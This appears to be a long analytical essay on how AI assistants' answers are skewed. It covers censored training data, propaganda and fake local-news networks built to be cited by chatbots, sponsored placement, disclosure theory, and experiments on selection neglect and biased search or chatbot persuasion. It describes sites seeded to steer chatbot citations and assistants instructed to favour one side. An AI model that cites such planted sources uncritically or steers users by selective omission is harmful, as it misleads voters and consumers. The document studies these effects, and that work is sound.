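A government that controls the news in a language can influence AI models without contacting their developers, because the models learn from what that government allows people to publish. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study published in *Nature* in May. ChatGPT said China is not generally considered a democracy when asked in English, but said it depends on the definition of democracy when asked in Chinese. The researchers saw the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom, but found no evidence that governments had intentionally tried to influence the chatbots. If they did not, the skew in ChatGPT was a side effect of deliberate censorship.

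Chatbots from Chinese companies often repeat Chinese propaganda. NewsGuard tested seven of them on ten false claims that Chinese state media or pro-China accounts had promoted, and they failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time, according to Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026). One claim was that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. When NewsGuard asked about it in Mandarin, DeepSeek repeated the claim and cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Microsoft's Copilot, an American assistant, also repeated the claim and cited a site that reportedly belongs to a Chinese government network of fake news sites.

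This audit counted false claims, so a chatbot could pass by leaving a subject out, or by describing a protest accurately but omitting the arrests that followed. To detect such omissions, auditors would need to measure each chatbot's coverage of the facts that Chinese censors suppress, in Chinese and in other languages.

### Pages written for chatbots

Website owners have long adapted their pages to rank well in search engines. Many now do the same for AI assistants, a practice often called generative engine optimisation. NOTUS reports that US political campaigns do this too. Two people who ran data analysis for Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign have built Caucus AI, a tool that records what Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT write about candidates in each state and which sources they use. Campaigns can use it to see which pages shape the answers about their candidates.

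Much of this is harmless or even useful. A candidate who states a clear position on housing makes it easier for an assistant to report it correctly. Some popular advice may not work. Zhang and colleagues found that cited pages in a question-and-answer format influenced answers slightly less than other cited pages, with average scores of 0.095 and 0.101. The most influential pages tended to be long and to contain definitions, figures, comparisons or step-by-step explanations. These are only correlations, because good writers may include more figures and definitions, and assistants may favour their pages for other reasons.

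Steering an assistant's selection becomes deceptive when a page hides who wrote it. In September 2026, NewsGuard tested seven chatbots with election prompts involving twelve partisan websites that look like local newspapers, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, but only one answer identified a site as partisan. The text of 7.7% of the answers named a partisan site and no other source.

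A site's name can mislead readers about who publishes it. *The Alaska Independent*, published by American Independent Media, and *The Alaska Navigator*, published by the Republican-aligned group One Nation, both covered Alaska's Senate race. The *Juneau Independent*, a real local newspaper, had to explain that it had no connection with *The Alaska Independent*. A reader who saw either partisan site cited in an answer would probably take it for a local paper.

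NewsGuard's prompts involved the sites it was looking for, so the 48.2% figure doesn't show how often partisan sites turn up in election answers generally. The differences between chatbots are also uncertain. ChatGPT cited a partisan site in 70.8% of its answers and Grok in 29.2%, but these percentages imply only 24 answers each, or 17 against 7. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published far more articles during the period, so the gap doesn't necessarily show that the chatbots favored them.

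NewsGuard has a financial interest in these results because alarming findings about other chatbots help sell its own chatbot and its $4.95-a-month browser extension, which shows NewsGuard's reliability ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. This is a reason to want a replication, which the magazine *Politico* did not attempt before publishing the audit.

A month later, the American public broadcaster NPR found something similar in its own test. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) reports that NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search on October 22 and 23. In 19 of its responses, ChatGPT cited a network of websites that promotes mostly Democrats. When NPR asked which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the most detailed published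 plan. It cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, which had published 16 stories, all of them about McCann.

ChatGPT's statement may be true. McCann could have had the most detailed *published* plan because somebody had created a website for it. A voter might still conclude that the other candidates cared less, when the difference was that nobody had built websites for them.

The sites were about five weeks old. The security firm VisionHeight found 37 of them, all set up on September 15 and all but one registered within eight minutes. They explicitly allowed AI crawlers and formatted their articles so that software could read them easily. NPR couldn't find out who ran them. The Democratic Party's House campaign committee and one of the candidates denied involvement.

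Gemini cited none of the sites, but it declined to answer seven of the questions. None of the sites appeared on the first page of Google's results either. Google's ranking may be better at excluding such sites, but NPR's test partly measured how Google performed after it had found the problem. In early October, at least one of the sites had appeared on the first page, above the election reference site Ballotpedia, and Google then took action against what it called a policy violation.

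### Advertisements inside ChatGPT

Companies can also pay openly to appear next to answers. The news site 404 Media ran its own ads inside ChatGPT and reported that advertisers can target conversation topics, or particular people by uploading their email addresses or phone numbers. These ads don't change the selection if they are kept separate from the answer and payments don't affect what the assistant retrieves or recommends.

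Paid promotion would be much harder to notice inside an assistant's answer than in a separate ad. An assistant could recommend a sponsor's hotel in the same tone as any other, or omit a cheaper competitor. Researchers have built assistants that promote sponsored products, such as books in one experiment.

As with licensing deals, outsiders could compare how often an assistant mentions a company before and after that company starts paying. They might still miss a broader effect, because a provider that earns money from travel ads has some reason to keep its assistant from suggesting staying at home, whichever airline or hotel is paying.

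### Russian sites and gaps in coverage

The Moscow-based Pravda network publishes huge numbers of articles with false claims. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that the network aims to influence chatbots rather than persuade readers directly, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Lawfare similarly argues that state propaganda outlets in general imitate real news media, often mainly to get false claims into AI models.

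Other researchers put more weight on gaps in the supply of reliable information. If the only pages about an invented scandal in a small Ukrainian town are Russian, a search for it will return Russian pages, whether or not anyone wrote them for chatbots. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that models rejected 93% of the false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that none had. Fact-checkers tend to choose widely known claims, which may be easier for models to reject anyway, so the fact-checks may explain only part of the difference.

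Both sides can be right, because a propagandist who wants to influence chatbots has good reason to choose subjects that few others cover. They disagree mainly about what to do. AI companies need to find and exclude the networks if volume alone can overwhelm good sources, but publishing a few reliable articles on neglected subjects might do more if the false claims get through mostly where good sources are missing. The 76% figure suggests that models usually handle false claims adequately even without a fact-check, which counts against the more alarming accounts.

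Citation counts can overstate the problem. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, found state-aligned propaganda in 57% of chatbots' answers about global conflicts. But an assistant may cite a Russian state agency to report what the Russian government claims, which a reader trying to understand a war may want to know. Such a citation is a problem if the answer doesn't identify the agency or leaves out what other sources found.

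### How chatbots compare with search engines

The risk of propaganda in chatbots is best judged by comparing them with the search engines they replace. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a comparison that NPR and NewsGuard ran in July and published in August. They took 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", about a monastery that Russia had shelled. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

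The chatbots clearly debunked the false narrative about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge it at all in 12 of 180 responses (7%). NPR counted a search page as a failure when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood, which happened on 18 of 120 pages (15%). This standard is lenient, because a page passed if it had a single good link, which the user might never open. But one of the four search engines was Yandex, which is Russian. If Yandex had produced 12 of the 18 failures, the other three would have failed at the same rate as the chatbots.

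NewsGuard's involvement makes the result more convincing, since it sells a rival chatbot and gains nothing from good news about the others. NPR, not NewsGuard, scored the answers. Chatbots also had some advantages over a list of links. ChatGPT pointed out that the numbers in the Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots had found him debunkings that existed only in Turkish.

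The AI summaries above search results did worse than chatbots or ordinary links, though they debunked most of the narratives. Google's summaries debunked them most of the time, while Microsoft Bing's usually failed to. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the failed responses contained useful context and links.

Some chatbot answers included the truth but made it easy to miss. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that no official source confirmed the numbers. Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in the answers where it failed to debunk a claim. Its sources seemed to matter, but the difficult questions may have had fewer good sources, so this doesn't prove that the sites caused the failures.

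The test provides little evidence about how chatbots handle partisan local news. The 16 stories about Sean McCann were accurate, so a chatbot couldn't debunk them as it could the claim that Ukraine bombed its own monastery. It would have to notice that they all came from a site that covers only one subject, and then either look for the other candidates' plans or tell the user where its information came from.

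### Telling deliberate skew from accidental skew

If an assistant never mentions criticism of its owner, the company may have instructed it not to, the newspapers that published the criticism may block the company's crawler, or training may have unintentionally caused the omission. The user would get the same answer in each case. Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions show how easily unintended behavior can look like the result of an instruction.

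The best evidence of deliberate steering is in the company's system prompts, lists of excluded sites, training guidelines and records of who changed them. Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore certain sources, but only xAI's internal records could confirm that an employee had added it without permission. Search logs would also help. If they show that the assistant retrieved critical articles and then left them out, lack of access can't explain the omission.

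Outsiders can narrow down the causes of a skew by changing one thing at a time. Developers can often use a model without the consumer product's system prompt, and if the skew disappears, the prompt is a likely cause. Miyazaki and Hall ran a similar test in Japan by switching off web search. Auditors can also ask an assistant about people who have received similar press coverage. If it reports lawsuits against every technology executive except its owner, a general shortage of articles can't explain the gap, but training still could, as the refusals about Taiwan suggest.

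Timing also gives clues. If an assistant's citations of critical newspapers fall sharply overnight while the newspapers keep publishing and allowing crawlers, the company has probably changed something, though it may only have updated its search software. To study propaganda, researchers could ask the assistant about a false claim every day and see whether its answers improve once a reliable article appears. If they do, a lack of reliable coverage was part of the problem, but this would not show why the propagandists wrote their pages.

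The publisher and the AI company can also have different intentions. Thirty-six websites were registered within eight minutes, which is strong evidence that somebody planned the network that promoted McCann. But it doesn't suggest that OpenAI wanted to help McCann, and ChatGPT probably cited the sites because they matched the question. That excuse is weaker once a company knows about the problem. After OpenAI replied to NPR's questions about the sites, NPR ran one query five more times, and ChatGPT cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon* every time.

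## Why readers do not correct for missing information

Users of AI assistants rarely know enough to correct for what an answer leaves out, and many people ignore missing information even when they know exactly why it is missing. A reader who knows that sellers and campaigns write pages for assistants could discount any answer that favours those sellers or campaigns. In theory, such suspicion can lead to full disclosure, because a sender who can't lie does best by revealing everything if readers assume the worst about whatever is left out.

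### Silence as bad news

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, the economist Sanford Grossman (1981) imagined someone selling boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. Only the seller knows how many are in each box. The seller can label a box or leave it blank, but any label has to be true. A seller with few apples would gain from leaving the box blank if buyers then assumed it held an average number.

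To see why this fails, suppose many sellers each have a box of apples, and every number from 0 to 100 is equally common. If no box has a label, buyers will pay for the average, 50 apples. Every seller with more than 50 would then gain by stating the number on a label. Once they have all done so, the unlabelled boxes hold between 0 and 50 apples, or 25 on average, so sellers with more than 25 now gain from a label too. The average for unlabelled boxes falls to about 12, then about 6, until only the empty boxes have no label. Economists call this process unravelling.

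Grossman's more surprising result is that a seller without competitors also has to reveal everything. Buyers can reason that a box with no label is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". They can also infer that "at least six" means exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven".

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who has data about a product and can conceal any of it but not misreport it. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that the salesman withholds only what is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything. In the earlier sleep supplement example, a reader who knew that researchers had run ten trials but heard about only three successes would conclude that the other seven had failed.

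Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones. The buyer concludes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported, but doesn't learn how bad they are. An 80-word AI answer has a similar limit, so even a perfectly rational reader could be unable to work out some of what it leaves out.

### Why users of assistants can't just assume the worst

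Unravelling requires readers to know what the sender could have shown them. Grossman's buyers can see the size of the box of apples and know that the seller has counted them. Milgrom's buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom suggested studying the case where the buyer can't verify how much data the salesman has, but did not explore it.

Most users of AI assistants are in that position. Somebody who asks about a supplement may not know how many trials researchers have run or how many of them the assistant found. If a medical journal blocks the assistant's crawler, the answer may leave out a trial published there whether or not it favours the supplement, so the omission is weak evidence about the trial's result.

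Readers also need to know what the sender wants. Buyers know that a salesman wants to sell, so they know which way to adjust. A user who distrusts OpenAI may still not know which candidate for Congress ChatGPT is likely to favour. Many omissions serve nobody's interest. An answer about a common medicine might not mention liver damage because the medicine doesn't cause any, and a reader who assumed the worst would avoid a safe treatment.

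The theory works best for facts that are easy to communicate and check, such as the weight of a diamond. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who would need to teach a patient four years of medicine to explain a contribution to ulcer research. The doctor could instead say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but the patient could not easily verify that. Evidence on a disputed medical or political question is often similarly hard to explain and check.

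Another difference is that Grossman's seller can label the box directly. A researcher whose trial had a surprising result can publish it, but can't make an assistant mention it. The people with the strongest reason to reveal a fact often don't decide whether it appears in the answer.

### How a sender can gain even when the reader knows the rule

An AI company could help users by telling them how its assistant selects information, but this would not necessarily make the selection harmless. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed that a sender can benefit from choosing what a perfectly rational receiver learns, even if the receiver knows exactly how the sender chose.

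The main example in "Bayesian Persuasion" is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants the right verdict. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, and must report the result honestly. The judge knows which investigation the prosecutor chose.

Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. With a perfect investigation, the judge convicts the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor can do better by choosing an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the result points to guilt, the probability that the defendant is guilty is

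$$P(\text{guilty}\mid\text{result})=\frac{0.3\times1}{0.3\times1+0.7\times\frac{3}{7}}=0.5$$

This is just enough for a conviction, so the judge convicts 60 defendants while knowing that half of them are innocent. The result barely depends on the model's assumption that an undecided judge convicts. If the investigation pointed to 29 innocent people instead of 30, guilt would be slightly more likely than innocence, and the judge would convict 59 defendants.

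The judge gets 70 of the 100 verdicts right by convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones. Acquitting everyone would also have produced 70 correct verdicts. The investigation therefore gives the judge information without increasing the number of correct verdicts, while the prosecutor gains 60 convictions.

In Grossman and Milgrom's models, sellers already know the facts when they decide what to reveal, so buyers can infer from silence that the facts are unfavorable. The prosecutor instead decides what to find out before knowing the result. Nobody can infer the missing details from the prosecutor's silence, because the investigation never produced them. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this to a school that gives only coarse grades, or a tobacco company that limits the precision of the health studies it commissions.

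An assistant's search and ranking rules are a little like the choice of investigation, since the company sets them before it knows what evidence the assistant will find for each question. A company that profits from selling supplements could publish a rule favouring short, confident pages, follow it exactly, and still sell more than if its assistant had used all the evidence. The comparison is limited, because companies have no preferred answer to most questions and users seldom know the rules.

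The sender still can't shift a rational receiver's beliefs in its favour on average. The judge puts the probability of guilt at 50% for 60 defendants and at 0% for the other 40, which averages to the original 30%. But if a reader takes each selection at face value, the sender can push their beliefs in the same direction every time.

### An illustration with ten items of evidence

A simple invented example shows how much each kind of disclosure could help. Suppose there are ten independent items of evidence about a claim, six for it and four against. Each item favours its side 2 to 1. An item for the claim, in other words, is twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false, and an item against the claim is the reverse. The reader starts at even odds. After *f* items for the claim and *a* items against it, the odds that it is true are

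$$2^{f}\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{a}=2^{f-a}$$

Together, the ten items give odds of 2², or 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Suppose an assistant shows five of the items for the claim and one against it.

| What the reader has | Odds for the claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All ten items | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Six items, taken at face value | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Six items, the selection rule and the total of ten | Between 1 to 1 and 256 to 1 | Between 50% and 99.6% |
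| Six items and the number on each side | 4 to 1 | 80% |

The naive reader in the second row does the arithmetic correctly, and 94% would be the right probability if the six items were all the evidence.

In the third row, the assistant has disclosed that it found ten items and that its rule is to show at most five for the claim and one against. The reader now knows that four items are missing but not which side they favour. The right answer is 50% if all four are against the claim, which makes the full split five to five, and 99.6% if all four are for it, which makes the split nine to one.

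A good statistician who averaged over these possibilities would arrive at about 81%. This is close to the correct 80%, but partly by luck, because the statistician would give the same answer if the real split were five to five or nine to one. Milgrom's sceptical buyer would assume that all four missing items were unfavourable and answer 50%, which is further from the truth than the naive answer of 94%. Extreme scepticism makes sense when a seller picks the best items, but not when items are missing because of a fixed limit on how many to show.

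Telling the reader how many items are on each side solves the problem without showing the missing four. This works so well only because the items are all independent and equally strong. If the four items against the claim were newspaper articles repeating one press release, they should count as one item. The full evidence would then be six items to one, making the claim 97% likely, and a reader who relied on the original counts would underestimate that probability.

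### Too little suspicion of silence

All these calculations assume that readers reason correctly about what they haven't seen. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption in a simple game. One player, the sender, had private information and could disclose or withhold it. The other, the receiver, then had to act on what the sender had or hadn't disclosed.

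Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. If unravelling had worked, they would have disclosed nearly everything. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender withheld something. Senders seem to have understood this, since how much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average.

Receivers behaved as if they had followed the argument only partway. In the apple example, suppose buyers realise that a blank box is worse than average and guess that it holds 20 apples. Sellers with fewer than 20 will then leave their boxes blank. Those boxes will hold about 10 apples on average, so despite their suspicion, buyers will pay for twice as many apples as they get.

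Buyers who open many boxes could learn from their disappointment. Jin and colleagues found that people were not suspicious enough of missing information "in the absence of repeated feedback", which suggests that experience can help. Users of AI assistants get much less of this feedback. Someone who buys a useless sleep supplement may sleep well for other reasons, and someone who votes after reading a one-sided answer may never find out what it left out.

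### Averaging only what is visible

Selection neglect is the tendency to treat the evidence one sees as if nothing had been filtered out. Enke (2020) studied it at the University of Bonn in *What You See Is All There Is*, using a task that removed most other reasons for error. A computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150. Participants estimated the average of the six and earned more for accurate estimates.

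Each participant saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computerised information source then showed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess. It added numbers from the other side only if it would otherwise have shown fewer than three. The source worked like a news feed that mostly shows people stories they agree with, except that all participants knew the rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start.

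In one task, the first number was 150. Participants who guessed "above 100" then saw 110, 150 and 110. The four visible numbers average 130. But the source would have shown any other number above 100, so the two missing numbers must each have been 50, 70 or 90, or 70 on average. The best estimate was therefore

$$\frac{150+110+150+110+70+70}{6}=110$$

A control group saw the same four numbers plus a 70 for each missing one, so it had the same information without having to infer any of it. Its average estimate was 109.8. The group that had to infer the missing numbers averaged 119.4, almost halfway between the right answer and the 130 that comes from ignoring them.

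Enke put all eight tasks on one scale, where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 is the average of the visible numbers:

$$\text{neglect}=\frac{\text{estimate}-\text{correct estimate}}{\text{average of visible numbers}-\text{correct estimate}}$$

For the task above, this gives (119.4 − 110) ÷ (130 − 110), or 0.47. Across all the tasks, the 74 people who had to infer the missing numbers scored 0.49 on average. Their mistakes reduced their expected earnings from the estimates to €6.33, compared with €10.32 for the 38 people in the control group.

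Few people corrected halfway, even though the average was near 0.5. In three versions of the experiment, with 224 participants in all, 60% were best described as either fully correcting for the missing numbers or fully ignoring them. Many people were too inconsistent from one task to the next to classify reliably, but among the 53% who could be, 87% did one or the other. This suggests that readers of AI answers either think of the missing information or don't, and that few routinely make a small allowance for it.

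### Forgetting the missing numbers or failing to calculate them

People might neglect missing information because it doesn't come to mind, or because they think of it but can't work out how to correct for it. Enke ran several further tests to separate these explanations.

Most participants could do the necessary calculation. When Enke asked directly for the average of numbers drawn only from above or below 100, almost 80% gave the right answer. In another version, participants saw four of eight numbers, picked at random, so they had no selection to correct for and only had to remember that the hidden numbers would average about 100. They still neglected the hidden numbers, in a pattern statistically indistinguishable from the one in the original version.

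People neglected missing numbers more when the visible ones were harder to work with. In a simple version of the task, every number was 70 or 130. In a complex version, half the possible numbers were still 70, but the others were 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 and 150. Enke analysed the tasks in which the first number was above 100, where every missing number had to be 70 in both versions. Correcting for the missing numbers was equally easy, but neglect was 0.25 to 0.29 higher in the complex version, even though people spent longer on it. Averaging the visible numbers apparently took so much attention that people forgot about the missing ones.

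A hint in the instructions and on the screen to "also pay attention to those randomly drawn balls that are not shown" reduced median neglect from 0.50 to 0.10 and average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30. The hint contained no new information, so its effect is strong evidence that many participants had simply not thought of the missing numbers. Some neglect remained, so a minority probably struggled with the reasoning.

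Participants who had practiced with feedback neglected the missing numbers as much as everyone else. They had completed six practice tasks in three rounds, and after each round saw the true averages and what their estimates would have earned. Jin and colleagues' finding suggests that people may need more practice than this, although the two games also differ in other ways. In earlier experiments, Enke showed participants the estimates of two other people who had done the same task, and most did not revise their own. Users may therefore gain little from discussing an AI answer with a friend who has read the same one.

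Correcting for missing information was far easier in the laboratory task than it is for users of an assistant. Participants knew how many numbers were missing, which rule had removed them and their likely values, and users typically know none of this. However, people may be more alert when they ask about politics or their own health than when they average numbers in a laboratory. It is less clear whether the complexity result applies to assistants. An answer full of figures and caveats may distract readers from what it leaves out, but a short summary could leave them more attention to think about what is missing.

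Unlike the hint, the general warning that a chatbot can make mistakes prompts users to look for false statements rather than missing information. Even a warning about missing information could help only to a limited extent, because someone reading about a supplement can't deduce the results of an unmentioned trial, whereas Enke's participants could work out the missing numbers once they thought of them.

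### Opening the cited sources

Users could make up for missing information by checking sources, but in the browsing records described earlier, people clicked a source in an AI Overview on about 1% of visits. A lack of links doesn't explain the low rate, since 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources and 1% cited just one, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which draws on 68,879 distinct searches from the same records.

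The 1% figure is approximate. Pew collected only the first three sources of each summary, so it missed clicks on any others. If a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew counted a click on it as a click on the summary. The first error lowers the figure and the second raises it, but correcting them is unlikely to make it large.

Google users often left without opening a result before AI summaries became common, and they still do when no summary appears. In about two-thirds of all the searches Pew studied, with and without summaries, the person went elsewhere on Google or left the site without clicking a result. This is often reasonable, since someone who wants to know when a shop closes has little to gain from a second source. Pew's records don't show how often people checked the answers that mattered most to them.

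Opening more links would correct only some omissions. A reader who opens a cited trial may find a caveat the assistant dropped, but the links lead only to sources the assistant selected. In the ten-item example, a reader who opened all six sources would still arrive at 94%, and would probably feel more certain after checking.

To find what a summary leaves out, readers must search again or look at the ordinary results, which people open less often when a summary appears. Even a careful reader needs a reason to keep looking. Someone who suspects that an answer about a supplement is one-sided can search for trials that found no effect, but a fluent answer with working links gives them little reason to suspect that.

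## What selected answers do to beliefs and choices

People who don't correct for missing information may still be hard to influence. They may already hold firm opinions, hear the other side from friends, or forget the answer by the next day. Researchers have measured how much a one-sided selection changes beliefs by showing different selections to different people and comparing their opinions afterwards.

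### The search engine manipulation effect

The best-known experiments of this kind used search results. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson named the search engine manipulation effect, a shift in voters' preferences towards a candidate when a search engine puts pages favouring that candidate at the top of its results. Epstein (2023) reprinted their paper in testimony to the US Senate.

The first three experiments each had 102 participants from the San Diego area. They read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates for prime minister of Australia in 2010, and said which of them they would vote for. They then used a mock search engine for up to 15 minutes and chose again. Everyone got the same 30 real search results, but in one of three orders: pages favouring Gillard first, pages favouring Abbott first, or a balanced mixture.

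The number of people choosing the favoured candidate rose by 48%, 63% and 37% in the three experiments. It also rose by 37% when Epstein and Robertson repeated the third experiment online with 2,100 Americans. Few participants noticed that the order was biased. In the third experiment, where a page favouring the other candidate appeared in third place, nobody showed any awareness of the bias.

These percentages are easy to misread. In the first experiment, the number choosing the favoured candidate rose from 31 to 46 across the two skewed groups, an increase of 48% (15 ÷ 31). Zweig points out in *Watching the watchers* that 14 of the 15 extra votes came from the group that saw Gillard's pages first. A real search engine would favour only one candidate, so adding the two groups' gains exaggerates how many people it could win over.

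The online experiment was larger, so it gives a better estimate. Gillard gained 172 votes among the 700 people who saw her pages first, and Abbott gained 88 among the 700 who saw his. But Gillard also gained 44 among the 700 who saw the balanced order, perhaps because the pages made her look like the better candidate. Compared with that group, a favourable ranking raised Gillard's vote share by 18 percentage points and Abbott's by 19. These effects are large, but only half the published 37%. The published figure is better read as an estimate of the change in the winning margin, because everyone who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

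The participants knew almost nothing about Gillard or Abbott, so nearly any information could have swayed them. During India's 2014 general election, Epstein and Robertson tested 2,150 undecided voters who knew the three main candidates well, and published a much smaller effect of 10.6%. Zweig calculates that each candidate gained between 2% and 4% of the people who saw the ranking favouring that candidate. The 80% figure that Epstein has often quoted comes from moderate Republicans in the American online sample. Researchers who examine many small subgroups will probably find a large shift in one of them by chance.

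Later experiments found similar effects. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, measured a shift of 39%. Warning people about the bias reduced the shift but did not eliminate it. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, tested topics other than elections on people who had no strong opinions about them. The shifts were 25% for artificial intelligence, 31% for fracking and 18% for whether people are born gay. These figures also combine both directions. In the artificial intelligence experiment, the favoured opinion gained 31 supporters among 246 people, or about 13%. Epstein took part in both studies, so replications by other teams would be more convincing.

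### AI summaries that take one side

A one-sided AI summary can change attitudes even when the other side's evidence is on the same page. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 US adults a mock search results page about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary that GPT-4o had written from those results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The summary added no information to what was already on the page.

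People who saw the benefits summary rated the food or additive 0.38 points more favourably on a six-point scale than people who saw no summary, and those who saw the harms summary rated it 0.40 points less favourably. Each effect is about a quarter of a standard deviation. An upward shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the no-summary group to above about 60% of it. The harms summary also affected what people said they would consume and which policies they supported, while the benefits summary had no clear effect on either. Placing a summary at the top of the page instead of the middle made a small difference, and only to attitudes.

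The best comparison is between the two kinds of summary, because they were the same length and came from the same set of results. They differed mainly in which of those results GPT-4o had used, and attitudes in the two groups differed by 0.77 points, or about half a standard deviation. Wording may have contributed to this difference, and so may repetition, since the favoured points appeared in both the summary and the results. Some of the points were false, as Xu and colleagues told participants afterwards, but people without a summary saw the same false points in their results.

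An assistant that shows only its own answer could have a larger effect, because its users don't see the opposing results underneath. But people who care about a question may look further, which these participants couldn't do because the links didn't work. The participants also gave their opinions within minutes, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasted.

An answer above the search results does not always add to their influence. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) put a box favouring one candidate above results that already favoured the same candidate, and the box did not significantly increase the shift in preferences. In another of their experiments, one spoken answer from a simulated voice assistant shifted preferences by more than 40%. The boxes contained sentences such as "Julia Gillard is the better candidate", so these experiments tested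 more than selection.

The order in which people encounter AI-written material may also matter. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From SERPs to Sound*, gave 483 people a results page with an AI summary and an AI-generated podcast on the same topic. Those who heard the podcast first changed their attitudes more than those who saw the results page first. Attitudes also changed more on moderately controversial topics, such as whether obesity is a disease, than on highly controversial ones, such as abortion.

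### Whether chatbots encourage one-sided questions

Users can also skew an answer themselves by asking only for evidence that supports their view. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) tested whether people do this more with chatbots than with search engines. Its 115 American participants researched a controversial topic, such as universal health care, using a list of search results, a GPT-4 chatbot or the same chatbot with references. All three systems searched the same balanced set of documents.

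The researchers subtracted the percentage of queries that opposed the user's existing view from the percentage that favoured it. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points for the search engine, 15.0 for the chatbot and 16.2 for the chatbot with references. People made about three and a half queries each with the chatbots, so this amounts to roughly one extra query favouring the user's view for every two people.

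These extra queries had little effect on opinions. Attitudes to the topic hardly changed in any group, and the essays participants wrote afterwards were equally one-sided in all three. But the chatbot groups more strongly preferred a new article that agreed with them over one that disagreed. Perhaps talking to a chatbot makes people express their existing opinions more without changing them.

Sharma and colleagues then gave 148 more people a chatbot that either shared or opposed their view. The chatbot had instructions to favour its own side and searched only documents that were neutral or supported that side. When it agreed with the user, the measure of one-sided queries was 42.9%, compared with 15.6% for the neutral chatbot. Users did not rate the agreeable chatbot as significantly more biased towards them than the neutral one. The chatbot that opposed users' views may have made their essays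 more balanced, but it had little effect on their attitudes or the questions they asked.

These results come from an early GPT-4 chatbot, and people may have learned to question assistants differently since then. The later experiments with summaries and podcasts fixed the content in advance, so they can't show whether users still ask one-sided questions. If users do, the sycophancy described earlier could make the answers more one-sided too.

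### Chatbots with a political bias

People sometimes move towards a chatbot's position even when it conflicts with their party's. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without telling them it might be biased. In one task, participants learned about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a type of marriage that is harder to end. Compared with members of their own party who used the neutral chatbot, Democrats who used the conservative one became more favourable to the conservative topics, and Republicans who used the liberal one became less favourable to them.

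In the other task, participants acted as a city mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the veterans' share by 5.5. After talking to the liberal one, Republicans raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. People who recognised the bias were influenced as much as those who didn't, but people who said they knew more about AI were influenced slightly less.

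The chatbots had instructions to take a side, so they could persuade through arguments and tone as well as through the facts they chose. In the budget task, 48% of participants asked for the chatbot's opinion, so the task was closer to taking advice than to looking something up. The first task was much more like a search, because about four in five participants started by asking what the topic was.

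On topics that liberals usually support, the neutral chatbot also made both Democrats and Republicans more liberal, and the liberal chatbot had no effect beyond that. Perhaps a fair description of these policies makes them sound appealing, or perhaps the neutral answers left out objections. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations without an agreed baseline for a neutral answer.

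### Persuasion by facts

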